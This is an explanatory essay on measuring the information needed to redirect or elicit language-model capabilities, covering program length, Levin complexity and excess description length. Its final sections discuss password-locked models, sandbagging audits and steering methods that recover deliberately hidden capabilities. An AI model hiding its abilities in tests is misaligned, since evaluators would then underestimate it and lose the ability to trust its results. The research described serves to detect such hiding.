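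Training data gave the best results at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. That order depends on which methods Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried. A rank-1 LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes about 42 million bits when stored at 16 bits per number, so it could only appear near the long end of the curve. The 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained takes 208 bits plus a script, which is less than the mathematics prompt takes. They used a different model, but a similar adapter might well belong at the short end.

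### Answers to earlier critics

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that accuracy keeps rising long after a thousand examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the definition should include a target score, because the last few points can require arbitrarily large amounts of information. For Olmo3-32B, reaching 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits as reaching 72.2%, and even the longest programs did not score much higher. Both sides can accept this answer, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since one can always choose a lower target.

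Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), who are not the Codex team, raised another objection. They called knowledge superficial if a model can use it after training only its output layer, the last matrix, which turns the network's internal vector into scores for the possible next tokens. Mathematics needed more than that, so they concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is not superficial. But their rule restricts where the network changes, and a change to the output layer alone can still contain a lot of information. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this layer has 4,096 × 128,000 numbers, or over 8 billion bits. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than other programs.

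A third line of work compresses the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. *BitDelta* (2024) reduces that change to one bit per weight, plus a scaling factor for each matrix, and still scores within one or two points of the fine-tuned model on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this is a poor estimate of the information added. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight makes 3 billion bits, while the dataset that produced the change takes 30 million. A program that stores the data and repeats the training is a hundred times shorter. (They write that one-bit results "understate" the information that fine-tuning adds, but these numbers show that they overstate it.)

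The same argument undermines one of the study's own results. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, almost exactly the size of 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. The program must therefore be a complete set of fine-tuned weights, which no longer needs the original model. But those weights also came from training on the 30-million-bit dataset. If the run can be repeated exactly, a program of a little over 30 million bits reaches the same 58.4%. The requirement is then at most about 4 megabytes, and the study's statement that a pre-trained model can need gigabytes of adaptation doesn't hold for this case. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried lower learning rates for the full-weight programs than for the data programs, which may explain why their curve doesn't show the shorter program reaching this score.

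### Before and after each stage of training

To see what each stage of training contributes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran their methods on untrained, pre-trained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B.

The best score on mathematics was 1.1% for an untrained Olmo3-7B and 67.6% for the pre-trained one. On instruction following, the untrained network reached 26.6% and the pre-trained one 68.5%. The 26.6% probably overstates the untrained network's ability, because IFEval checks rules such as "do not use commas", which even meaningless text can satisfy.

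These results show that an untrained network cannot learn to solve the problems from the mathematics dataset alone, but they don't rule out a program of the same length that would succeed. A program of about 112 billion bits could contain all 7 billion weights of the fine-tuned model, so it would score 67.6% whatever network it started from. The untrained network's curve stops at 1.1% because the search for a program used only the task's own data.

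Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instructions. For both post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as a precise sense in which post-training brings out what pre-training had taught, since a short program is now enough to reach strong performance.

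Teaching a model new information would also shorten the programs. If a model learns a list of facts it had never seen, a one-line question can then retrieve them, and the conditional complexity falls sharply, as it did here. The post-training of both models included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the examples that a program had to supply to the pre-trained model were already, at least in part, in the weights of the post-trained one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the effect. To separate out this contribution, they also ran the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they report those results only as curves.

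The two versions of each model also differ by more than post-training. The pre-trained versions come from the end of the first training stage, and both models trained further before post-training. SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens, 40% as many as in its first stage. Olmo3-7B's intermediate training was only about 2.5% of its first stage, so its curves are better evidence about the effect of post-training.

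### Comparing models of different sizes

A bit is the same in every network, unlike a rank or a soft-prompt vector. On mathematics, larger models appear to need far fewer bits to reach a fixed target. For a target of 60%, Olmo3-32B needs at most 4,358 bits and Olmo3-7B at most 5 million, while no program brought SmolLM3 to that target.

Both numbers are upper bounds, so a better prompt for the smaller Olmo3 model could narrow the gap. SmolLM3 is harder to compare with either model because it belongs to another family and was trained on different text, so the two Olmo3 models provide the only comparison of size within a family.

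There is no such trend on instructions. All three models reached their best scores with programs only slightly longer than 10 million bits. These scores differ between models, so even this comparison holds only if one accepts each model's own best score as the target.

A larger model usually predicts text better, so the same examples and prompts take fewer bits to store, but a LoRA adapter of the same rank takes more, as with the two Llama 3 models. If the shortest program uses data and prompts for a large model but an adapter for a small one, the comparison partly measures how inefficient each kind of storage is. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that ordinary zip compression would shorten the full-weight files by about a fifth, but did not use it because it slowed the experiments.

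### An upper bound on one term of a difference

Since every measured length is only an upper bound, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to lower their own curves. They trained a model on a small set of examples, recorded how each batch changed each layer, and then used the remaining data to learn how strongly to apply each change. The program would need to store only those examples and the learned strengths. They experimented extensively but found no clear improvement. They say the curves may already be nearly as low as possible, or the idea may have been a poor one.

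The larger difficulty is calculating I, the information the model holds about the task. This requires subtracting C(T, d | θ) from the complexity of the task without any model. A short program helps only with C(T, d | θ), and nobody has a useful lower bound for the other term. Solving school mathematics in English very plausibly takes a long program, but the subtraction needs a number for its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define the hypothesis through the conditional complexity alone and assume that their tasks are complex.

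They propose using I to measure how much easier a dangerous task becomes when a developer publishes a model's weights. If I is low, publication adds little. Low conditional complexity alone doesn't show that publication makes the task much easier, because the task might have a short program even without the model. A high measured length also doesn't prove that publication is safe, because a better search might find a shorter program.

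### Hidden search and Levin's complexity

A program's length can leave out much of the work behind it, as the instruction-following data shows. IFEval has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues took 15,000 requests written for reinforcement learning and had Olmo3-32B Thinking, a post-trained model, write ten answers to each. They kept the correct answers and removed duplicates, which left 37,000 examples. A data program's length includes whichever of those examples it stores, but not the computation used to generate the 150,000 answers or to train the model that wrote them.

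Searching for short programs without such help takes far more computation. *C-tests* are letter puzzles whose difficulty is the length of the shortest program that continues the series. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that finding this length for a program of 15 symbols required running over 2 trillion programs.

Measuring length alone also leaves a loophole, which Hernández-Orallo describes. A program with unlimited time to practise on a task can try every possible program in turn and keep the best one. The instructions for this search are short, so almost any task would count as simple. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out that a very short program is not much use if it takes a million years to answer.

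The standard remedy is Levin's complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the current definition for producing a string x with access to a string y:

Kt(x | y) = smallest value of |M| + log₂ t (rounded up), where program M outputs x from y within t steps

Hernández-Orallo's version for tasks takes the smallest sum over all programs that reach the target. In one of his examples, a subject sees two panels of dots and picks the one with fewer. A simple program can avoid counting by checking random points on each panel and choosing the panel where fewer points hit a dot. It is right 74.6% of the time with 10 points per panel, 85.0% with 50 and 86.8% with 100. The three versions have almost the same length. If the target is 80%, the 50-point version has a lower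 Levin measure than the 100-point version, because doubling the number of points adds about one bit.

The logarithm comes from universal search, a method that runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of length l a share of 2^(−l) of the time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^l × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that total is l + log₂ t, which is Levin's complexity. Levin (2026) states in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, that trying candidates in order of this complexity is the fastest way to solve any search problem, up to a constant factor. The constant is so large that Hutter calls the method inapplicable in this form. But the measure does close the loophole, because trying 2^n possibilities adds n bits to a program's complexity.

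Levin's measure gives little weight to the computation used to redirect a language model. Suppose a data program fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 examples, which takes 7.2 × 10^16 operations, and repeats this training for every question it answers. Its running time adds 56 bits. A program that only has the model process 500 tokens takes about 8 × 10^12 operations, which adds 43 bits. Retraining the whole model for each question therefore adds only 13 bits more, while the programs themselves are thousands or millions of bits long.

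Levin's complexity also assumes that the search is blind. On that assumption, finding a 654-bit prompt takes around 10^197 attempts, although a person could write such a prompt in minutes by listing a few solved problems. Gradient descent likewise finds adapters of millions of bits in a few hours, because each step uses information about which direction reduces the error. In these cases, the measure makes the search look impossible and the running time look negligible.

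Adding the base-2 logarithm of the operation count to program length would be most misleading for reinforcement learning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't include reinforcement learning among their methods, but it fits their definition. A program could store a training script, one mathematics problem and its answer, and have the model make two million attempts at the problem when the program runs, as in the experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues. The problem and answer would probably take a few hundred bits. At 100 tokens per attempt, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would need about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, which adds 61 bits. Processing a 500-token prompt and answer with the same model would take less than a millionth of that computation, but would add only about 20 fewer bits. Operations would have to be reported separately from bits to show who has the resources to redirect a model.

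## Information absorbed during training: excess description length

Program length counts every bit in an intervention, whether or not it improves the model. Training answers contain arbitrary word choices, typing errors and other noise, and a program that stores the answers must also store the noise. Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL), which counts only the information in the training answers that improves the model's predictions on new examples.

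### Sending answers to someone with the same model

EDL builds on prequential ("predictive sequential") coding, which the statistician Philip Dawid set out in 1984. Donoway and colleagues explain it with a story about Alice, who has fine-tuned a model, and Bob, who wants a copy. Sending him the trained weights might take billions of bits. But Bob already has the original model, the training questions in order and the exact training procedure. He lacks only the answers, or labels, so Alice sends him those:

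1. Alice and Bob each run their copy of the current model on the next question and get the same probability for every possible label.
2. Alice encodes the correct label. If the model gave it probability q, this takes −log₂ q bits, which is also the model's loss on that label.
3. Bob decodes the label using the same probabilities.
4. Both train their copies on the question and its label, so the copies stay identical.

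After Bob receives the last label, he has Alice's model. Further passes through the data add nothing to the message, because he already has all the labels. The message's length is therefore the sum of the losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, each measured before the model trains on that label.

Part of that message concerns only these particular labels. Even the finished model would need some bits to encode each new label, and the average number is its test loss, L_test. EDL subtracts what it would need for n new labels:

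EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

In an invented elicitation run, the model already has the capability. Its losses on four labels are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and its final test loss is 0.5 bits per label. Encoding these labels during training takes 5 bits, while encoding four new labels at the final test loss would take 2, so the excess description length (EDL) is 3 bits. In an invented teaching run, the model lacks the capability. Its loss stays at 3 bits for 50 labels, then falls evenly to 0.5 over the next 50. Encoding these labels takes 150 + 87.5 = 237.5 bits, while encoding a hundred new labels at a final test loss of 0.5 would take 50, so EDL is 187.5 bits.

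Both models start at 3 bits per label and end at 0.5, so testing them before and after training would show no difference between the runs, but their EDLs differ by a factor of about 60. In the elicitation run, the model absorbs 3 bits, which save 2.5 bits on every later label.

### From a fixed target to the loss achieved

Voita and Titov (2020) used description length for probing, which is training a small classifier on a network's internal representations to find out what they encode. Donoway and colleagues credit them, along with Blier and Ollivier (2018), with splitting a dataset's description length into a part for the data and a part for the model. The model's part reflects what the parameters have captured, and EDL builds on that idea.

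The measure most closely related to excess description length (EDL) is surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney and colleagues introduced for comparing representations. SDL takes the length of the same message but subtracts n × L*, where L* is the lowest expected loss that any setting of the model's weights could reach. Nobody knows L* for a language model. EDL replaces L* with the test loss the run achieved, so anyone can compute EDL from a training log and a test set. EDL is never larger than SDL, and the two are equal if training reaches the optimum.

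This makes the measure practical, but it also removes the fixed target. Suppose the teaching run stops after 50 labels, with the loss still at 3 bits per label when 0.5 was possible. SDL is high, at 50 × 2.5 = 125 bits, but EDL is zero because the model learned nothing that helps with new labels. A low EDL can therefore mean either that the model needed to learn very little or that it failed to learn, and telling which requires looking at the improvement in performance.

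Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make predictions on new data worse. Training for too long can break this condition, and EDL may then fall below zero. They also describe EDL as an upper bound on how much training improves the expected loss. Their own decomposition implies the reverse. With L₀ as the starting loss and L̄ as the average loss during the first pass,

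L₀ − L_test = (L₀ − L̄) + EDL / n

Under the same condition, the term in brackets isn't negative, so EDL per example is at most the improvement. Both runs improve by 2.5 bits per label, but EDL per example is 0.75 in the elicitation run and 1.87 in the teaching run, where most of the improvement came late.

### Random labels and a decisive example

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to illustrate what EDL counts. In the simplest, the labels are random. If there are ten equally likely labels, encoding each one takes about 3.3 bits, and encoding a thousand of them takes about 3,300. After training, each new label still takes 3.3 bits, so EDL is zero. A network may use many parameters to memorise such labels, as Li and colleagues' network did, but EDL doesn't count this because memorising random labels doesn't help to predict new ones.

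Another toy model shows how a single example can identify the task. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. If the answer is "yes", the learner had given it a probability of 1 in 1,024, so encoding the label takes 10 bits, and only one rule remains possible. If that rule then predicts every later label perfectly, EDL is 10 bits. A pre-trained model may be in a similar position when it has several relevant skills and nothing yet indicates which one the user wants.

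The example is atypical. Before seeing the label, the learner expected "no" with near certainty, and a "no" would have ruled out only one rule. Averaged over both outcomes, the label provides about 0.01 bits. It is mathematically impossible for a label with little uncertainty of its own to provide many bits about the rule on average, although Donoway and colleagues write that it can. A yes-or-no label can provide many bits only when it is surprising. The labels for a language model are often whole sentences or worked solutions, which can easily contain more than a few bits.

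EDL also gives little weight to skills that the test rarely requires. If a rule saves 1 bit per label but applies to only 1% of the questions, learning it lowers the average test loss by just 0.01 bits. So a model could learn a rare but very important skill with little effect on its EDL.

### Learning many concepts

The toy model for teaching assumes that a task consists of K separate concepts. Each training example covers one of them at random, and the model knows a concept once it has seen one example of it. Knowing the concept lowers the loss on its labels by Δ bits. After n examples, the expected share of concepts still unknown is about e^(−n/K), and adding up the losses gives

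EDL = KΔ × (1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K))

The table shows the result for 100 concepts that save 2.5 bits each.

| Examples | Concepts seen | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 39% | 23 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 63% | 66 | 0.66 |
| 179 | 83% | 134 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 99% | 240 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 250 | 0.25 |

Total EDL levels off at KΔ, or 250 bits, once the model has learned every concept. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 × K examples and then falls, because later examples mostly repeat concepts the model has already learned.

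Donoway and colleagues propose this rise as a sign of teaching. In elicitation, they expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows. The invented runs fit this pattern if the test loss after each label equals the loss on the next label. In the elicitation run, EDL per example is 2 bits after one label, 1.5 after two, 1 after three and 0.75 after four. In the teaching run, it is zero after 50 labels, 1.0 bits after 75 and 1.87 after 100. If training continues with the loss at 0.5, EDL per example falls back to 0.94 bits after 200 labels.

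They propose two further signs. Relative to the improvement, total EDL should be small in elicitation and large in teaching. A small adapter should also start to underperform full fine-tuning at fewer absorbed bits per trained parameter in elicitation than in teaching.

However, the formula gives a curve of the same shape for every K. With three missing concepts instead of 100, EDL per example still rises at first, but it peaks at about five examples. An experimenter whose smallest dataset has ten examples would see only the fall and would classify the run as elicitation. In this toy model, elicitation and teaching differ only in how many concepts are missing, so whether the rise is visible depends partly on the size of the smallest dataset.

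### Quick learning of the answer format

A task often requires both a format and a skill, and models usually learn the format much faster. Suppose a wrong format and a missing skill each initially add 2 bits to the loss on every label. The loss from the wrong format falls linearly to zero over the first 10 examples, while the loss from the missing skill takes 1,000 examples to do the same.

| Examples | EDL per example from format | EDL per example from skill | Total |
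|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Excess description length (EDL) per example drops by four fifths between 10 and 100 examples, which looks like elicitation, even though the model has acquired only a tenth of the skill at 100 examples. The rise in EDL per example that points to teaching appears only in larger datasets.

To avoid this mistake, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the actual answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand with instructions or a few solved examples. The answer tokens are easy to identify in a multiplication problem, where the answer is a number, but in an essay or a computer program it is hard to tell which tokens belong to the format.

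Conversely, EDL can be large even when a model learns no mathematics. Suppose a model can already solve the problems, but its training data consists of 300-token solutions in one author's style. If the model takes 100 solutions to learn the style, and its loss during that time averages 0.1 bits per token above its final loss, the style adds 3,000 bits to EDL, which is 16 times the total for the teaching run.

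### Experiments on models with and without prior knowledge

Donoway and colleagues summarise the results of a companion study, apparently *Bits That Count*. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the 1-billion-parameter TinyStories-1B. TinyStories is a dataset of very simple children's stories, so a model trained on it has presumably seen little arithmetic. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

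The proposed difference in EDL per example appeared across these model families, sizes and tasks. In many cases where the model already had the capability, a few bits in a single example were enough to bring out much of its maximum performance. *Bits That Count* reports that teaching a capability the model lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew beforehand. The researchers first taught a model multiplication in operator notation, presumably with problems such as "3 × 4 = 12". They then measured EDL on a related task that had previously shown the pattern of teaching. The task now showed the pattern of elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between, say, arithmetic and science questions, which differ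 in many ways besides how much the model already knows about them.

When the labels were shuffled at random in a control experiment, excess description length (EDL) dropped almost to zero, as the toy model predicts. This confirms that EDL doesn't simply measure how much training took place. The experiment can't show whether the model had a capability before training, since shuffled labels leave nothing to elicit or teach.

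### Predicting when LoRA falls behind

The experiments also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. Dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters gives the bits absorbed per parameter. LoRA fell clearly behind above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, and above 1 bit or more in teaching. *Bits That Count* reports that such limits reliably predict when LoRA will underperform. (*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* had counted how many weights need training; EDL per parameter shows how much information they absorb.)

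A rank-1 adapter in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 2.6 million parameters, so its elicitation threshold would be 26,000 to 260,000 bits and its teaching threshold at least 2.6 million bits. A task that adds 500,000 bits would therefore be too much for the adapter if the model already had the capability, but not if the capability were new.

This is odd if the threshold marks the point where an adapter runs out of capacity, because the amount a parameter can store shouldn't depend on whether the information is new. Donoway and colleagues call the thresholds empirical and leave their theoretical basis open. Elicitation may require so few bits in total that performance levels off while most of the adapter's capacity is still unused. The threshold would then depend more on how much information the task requires than on how much the adapter can hold. Either way, using the threshold to choose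 an adapter's size requires knowing beforehand whether the task involves elicitation or teaching, because the two thresholds are at least ten times apart.

### What changes the number

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model and data. Donoway and colleagues compare two learning rates, one a tenth of the other, on the same simple problem. If both runs reach the same final loss, the slower one has the higher EDL because its loss stays high for longer. If both stop early, the slower one may have the lower EDL because it has learned less. A better method could raise or lower EDL, whereas it could only lower most other effort figures, which are upper bounds.

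Batch size has a similar effect. The model's weights don't change within a batch, so Alice has to encode every label in it with the same weights. If the four examples in the elicitation run formed a single batch, each label would take 3 bits. If further passes then brought the model to the same final test loss, EDL would be 12 − 2 = 10 bits instead of 3. A batch of 32 would raise it to at least 80 bits. An experimenter can therefore show that a few bits were enough only by using very small batches or very few examples.

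Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the training algorithm fixed in any comparison, which is hard to do fairly for models of different sizes because they may need different learning rates. For comparing such models, EDL per example has an advantage over adapter rank, since a bit means the same in both models and the examples can be identical. EDL per token is comparable only if the models also divide text into the same tokens. EDL per trained parameter changes with network size, as does an adapter's parameter count at a fixed rank.

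Small EDL values are also hard to measure because EDL is the difference between two sums that both grow with the dataset. If losses on individual labels vary by about 1 bit, the random error in the sum over 10,000 labels is around 100 bits, which would hide an EDL of 3 bits. Measuring EDL reliably for elicitation therefore requires small datasets and many repeated runs.

Another limitation is that EDL doesn't count the information in the questions, because Bob has them from the start. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. If every training question came with such a passage, the labels would take few bits and EDL would be low, because it wouldn't count the facts in the passages. EDL also leaves out the work of choosing the questions, such as finding the one question that separated one rule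 from the other 1,023.

EDL also doesn't measure computation. Ten more passes through the data don't lengthen Alice's message, and affect EDL only by changing the final test loss. The measure doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts and Alice has no fixed labels to send, so EDL can't be calculated for the one-problem experiment or the 13-parameter adapter.

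### Comparison with the length of a whole program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use prequential coding in their data programs, but they include the questions and the script in a program's length and don't subtract what the finished model still can't predict. The next table gives both measures for the two invented runs, assuming 50 bits per question and a script of 3,700 bits, about the length of their script for running a prompt. A script that trains the model would probably be longer.

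| | Elicitation run | Teaching run |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5 | 237.5 |
| Same number of new labels, encoded by the finished model | 2 | 50 |
| **EDL** | **3** | **about 187** |
| Questions | 200 | 5,000 |
| Script | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| **Program length (labels, questions and script)** | **3,905** | **about 8,940** |

The teaching run takes about 60 times as much information as the elicitation run when measured by EDL, but only 2.3 times as much when measured by program length, because the questions and the script account for more of that length than the labels do. EDL is therefore far more sensitive to the difference between the runs, provided the experimenter has handled format, batch size and learning rate well.

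Program length is the better guide to what somebody would need to redirect the model. Even with an EDL of 3 bits, Bob needed all 5 bits of labels, the questions and the training procedure to rebuild Alice's model, because there is no way to send only the part that generalises. Program length also covers any method, while EDL describes a single training run, so a prompt that brings out the capability without training can have a program length but has no EDL.

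## Does low effort show that the capability was already there?

The effort of redirecting a model, in whatever unit, is only indirect evidence of what the model could do beforehand. Some capabilities need very little teaching, so a model redirected with little effort may have learned the capability in the process rather than already having it. An existing capability can also take a lot of effort to elicit if the method is inefficient. In a safety test, wrongly concluding that a capability was missing is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes a capable model look harmless.

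Probability theory shows what evidence would help. Suppose an evaluator allows a fixed budget, such as one demonstration, and the model reaches the target score. Then

odds that the capability was present = previous odds × P(success | present) / P(success | absent)

If the odds that a model has the capability are even beforehand, and the method succeeds on 95% of models with the capability and 5% of models without it, a success raises the odds to 19 to 1. If the method instead succeeds on 90% of the models without it, a success raises the odds only to about 1.06 to 1. A failure multiplies the odds by P(failure | present) / P(failure | absent). If the method works on only 10% of the models that have the capability and on none of the others, a failure lowers even odds only to 0.9 to 1, which is very weak evidence that the capability is absent.

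Researchers can estimate P(success | present) by deliberately hiding a capability and trying to recover it. Estimating P(success | absent) requires models that certainly lack the capability, and most published effort figures don't include results from such models.

### Recovering a capability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and to answer like a much weaker model when it doesn't. Testing a model with the password shows that it has the capability. The researchers count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English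 dictionary.

They then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password, using 7-billion-parameter models and four main tasks. Repeated training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it on three of the tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics and explaining mistakes in programs. On these three, 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred demonstrations.

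Part of that difference comes from the unit. An MMLU answer is one letter out of four, so 300 answers contain at most 600 bits. A single program of 300 tokens, at roughly one bit per token, contains about 300 bits. MMLU needs hundreds of times as many examples, but perhaps only twice as many bits of training answers. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise suggest that the longer answers are more informative and harder to memorise.

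Demonstrations from Llama-7B, which often got the answers wrong, were much less effective. The locked models became better than Llama-7B but usually stayed well below their own scores with the password, however many demonstrations they trained on. An evaluator with only those demonstrations would have underestimated the models. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 had this weakness, because those tests used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

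They also tried reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. In one version the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in total. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programs and explanations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's initial answers were so poor that it failed to find good solutions to reinforce. One demonstration had brought out most of the same mathematical ability, so the effort required for a capability that was certainly present ranged from one demonstration to more than 32,000 attempts.

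These figures may underestimate the effort needed to recover capabilities that nobody hid on purpose. The fine-tuning that installed the lock also trained the models to do the task well whenever the password was present, which may have made the strong behaviour easier to recover. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter networks, networks that learned the lock together with the task needed two to four times as many demonstrations as networks that learned the lock afterwards.

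The study also contains a rough control, though the researchers didn't present it as one. To produce the weak answers for most tasks, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems, about 380 in programming or 1,250 in mathematics. Pythia remained much worse, so hundreds of demonstrations did less for a weak model than one did for a locked model. But Pythia is a seventh of the size and comes from another model family, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations a 7-billion-parameter model without the skill would have needed.

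### Harder cases and honest models

Hofstätter and colleagues compared password-locked models with a second kind whose capabilities were more robustly hidden. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the capabilities of both kinds. Steering, which alters the network's internal activations as it runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the more robustly hidden kind, so someone who tried only prompts would have concluded that those models couldn't program.

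The failure of steering depended on the type of steering. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured a model's activations while it performed at full strength, then set the locked model's activations to match along a few directions. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores in eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find a direction. The method also recovered 94 and 99% in two of Hofstätter and colleagues' password-locked models and 44% in a third, but nothing in a reproduction of the more robustly hidden kind.

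Two to five pairs is very few, but each pair includes a case where the same model shows the capability. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a model has a capability may have no such case, so Le and colleagues' method is better suited to recovering a capability than to finding out whether one exists.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on sandbagging, which is hiding one's ability in a test. One team prepared two models that hid abilities on certain tests and three honest ones for comparison, and another team had to identify which were hiding abilities. The most effective method was to train each model many times over on one correct demonstration and keep the version that improved most on the test. This fully restored both hiding models, though the second team ran out of time to try it on the test where one of them, Oak, was hiding,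 and the researchers ran it there later. Oak gained about 35 points on that test. The password that unlocks its hidden ability raised its score by only 13, so more than 20 of the 35 points must have come from something other than removing the lock.

The honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the second team continued to wrongly suspect it. The team classified only two of the five models correctly. An honest reference model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Keeping the best of many saved versions probably inflated all these gains somewhat.

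However, the honest models may also have been able to answer the extra questions all along and just used their ability badly, in which case the demonstration drew out an existing capability in them too. Taylor and colleagues show that a quick gain is poor evidence of deliberate hiding, but their experiment leaves P(success | absent), the probability of success when the capability is absent, unknown.

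### Images and proteins with 0.1% of the weights

Evidence about absent capabilities comes from tasks with no obvious connection to a network's training. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling values, which total about 107,000 parameters for small images, or 0.086% of the network. The resulting network classified 98.0% of handwritten digits correctly. It also identified which of 1,195 folds a protein had from its amino acids 12.7% of the time, compared with 9% for a transformer trained fully on that task.

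GPT-2 learned from text, so it's hard to say that it could already classify images. Lu and colleagues suggest that its attention layers had learned a kind of computation that works on any sequence. They tested this by repeating the experiment with random weights in the frozen layers. This version scored lower on most tasks. On the digits it scored 91.7%, about the same as a linear classifier working directly on the pixels.

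The comparison depended heavily on the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate for nearly all their tasks. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, searched for the best rate for each version and got the following accuracies.

| Task | Frozen random layers | Frozen pre-trained layers | Pre-trained, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
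| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Small photographs | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Small photographs in grey, one pixel at a time | 44.2% | 54.7% | 67.8% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that training the small set of parameters was about as good as training everything. With tuned learning rates, training everything was clearly better on the photographs, and the benefit of pre-training shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5 on the digits. All three tasks have ten classes, so guessing scores about 10%. The random layers achieved 99% of the pre-trained layers' improvement over guessing on the digits, and 92% and 77% on the two photograph tasks. So the low effort on the digits is not evidence that GPT-2's pre-training had taught it anything relevant.

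Tuning sometimes increased the advantage of pre-training, as on the single-pixel photographs, where it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. A badly tuned control can therefore hide a real difference as well as create a false one.

The 0.086% is also larger than it sounds, because it amounts to 107,000 trained numbers. Li and colleagues needed only 750 to teach a random network the digits to 90% of its full score, so training 107,000 could teach a network much that it didn't already know. Pre-training clearly helped on the single-pixel photographs. Since GPT-2 had trained on text, the likeliest explanation is that it had learned generally useful mechanisms, such as ways to combine information from distant positions.

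### Arithmetic in an untrained network

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, used no pre-training. They froze the layers of two-layer transformers at random weights and trained only the embeddings, the tables that turn input tokens into vectors and the final vector back into a token. The next table compares the results with those of small networks in which they trained all the weights.

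| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a given marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The test for addition modulo 199 used pairs of numbers that the network hadn't trained on, so the network hadn't just memorised a table of sums. Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present before any training and only need a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs.

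The frozen layers must have computed part of the solution, because an embedding handles each number separately and something else has to combine the two. Training supplied another part by arranging the number embeddings in circles, an order they didn't have before. Circles suit this kind of addition because the sums wrap around at 199, as the hours do on a clock. Under the password study's definition, embeddings like these are closer to the dictionary than to the request to imitate a translator.

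Width matters because a wider random network computes more combinations of its inputs, and training the embeddings can select the useful ones. Zhong and Andreas found that the method works best when the task needs few dimensions compared with the width. It seems more accurate to say that the wide network had general computations that training could use for addition than to say that it could already add. If success with trained embeddings proved a prior capability, the wide network would have been able to add before it was trained on any numbers, and the narrow one would not.

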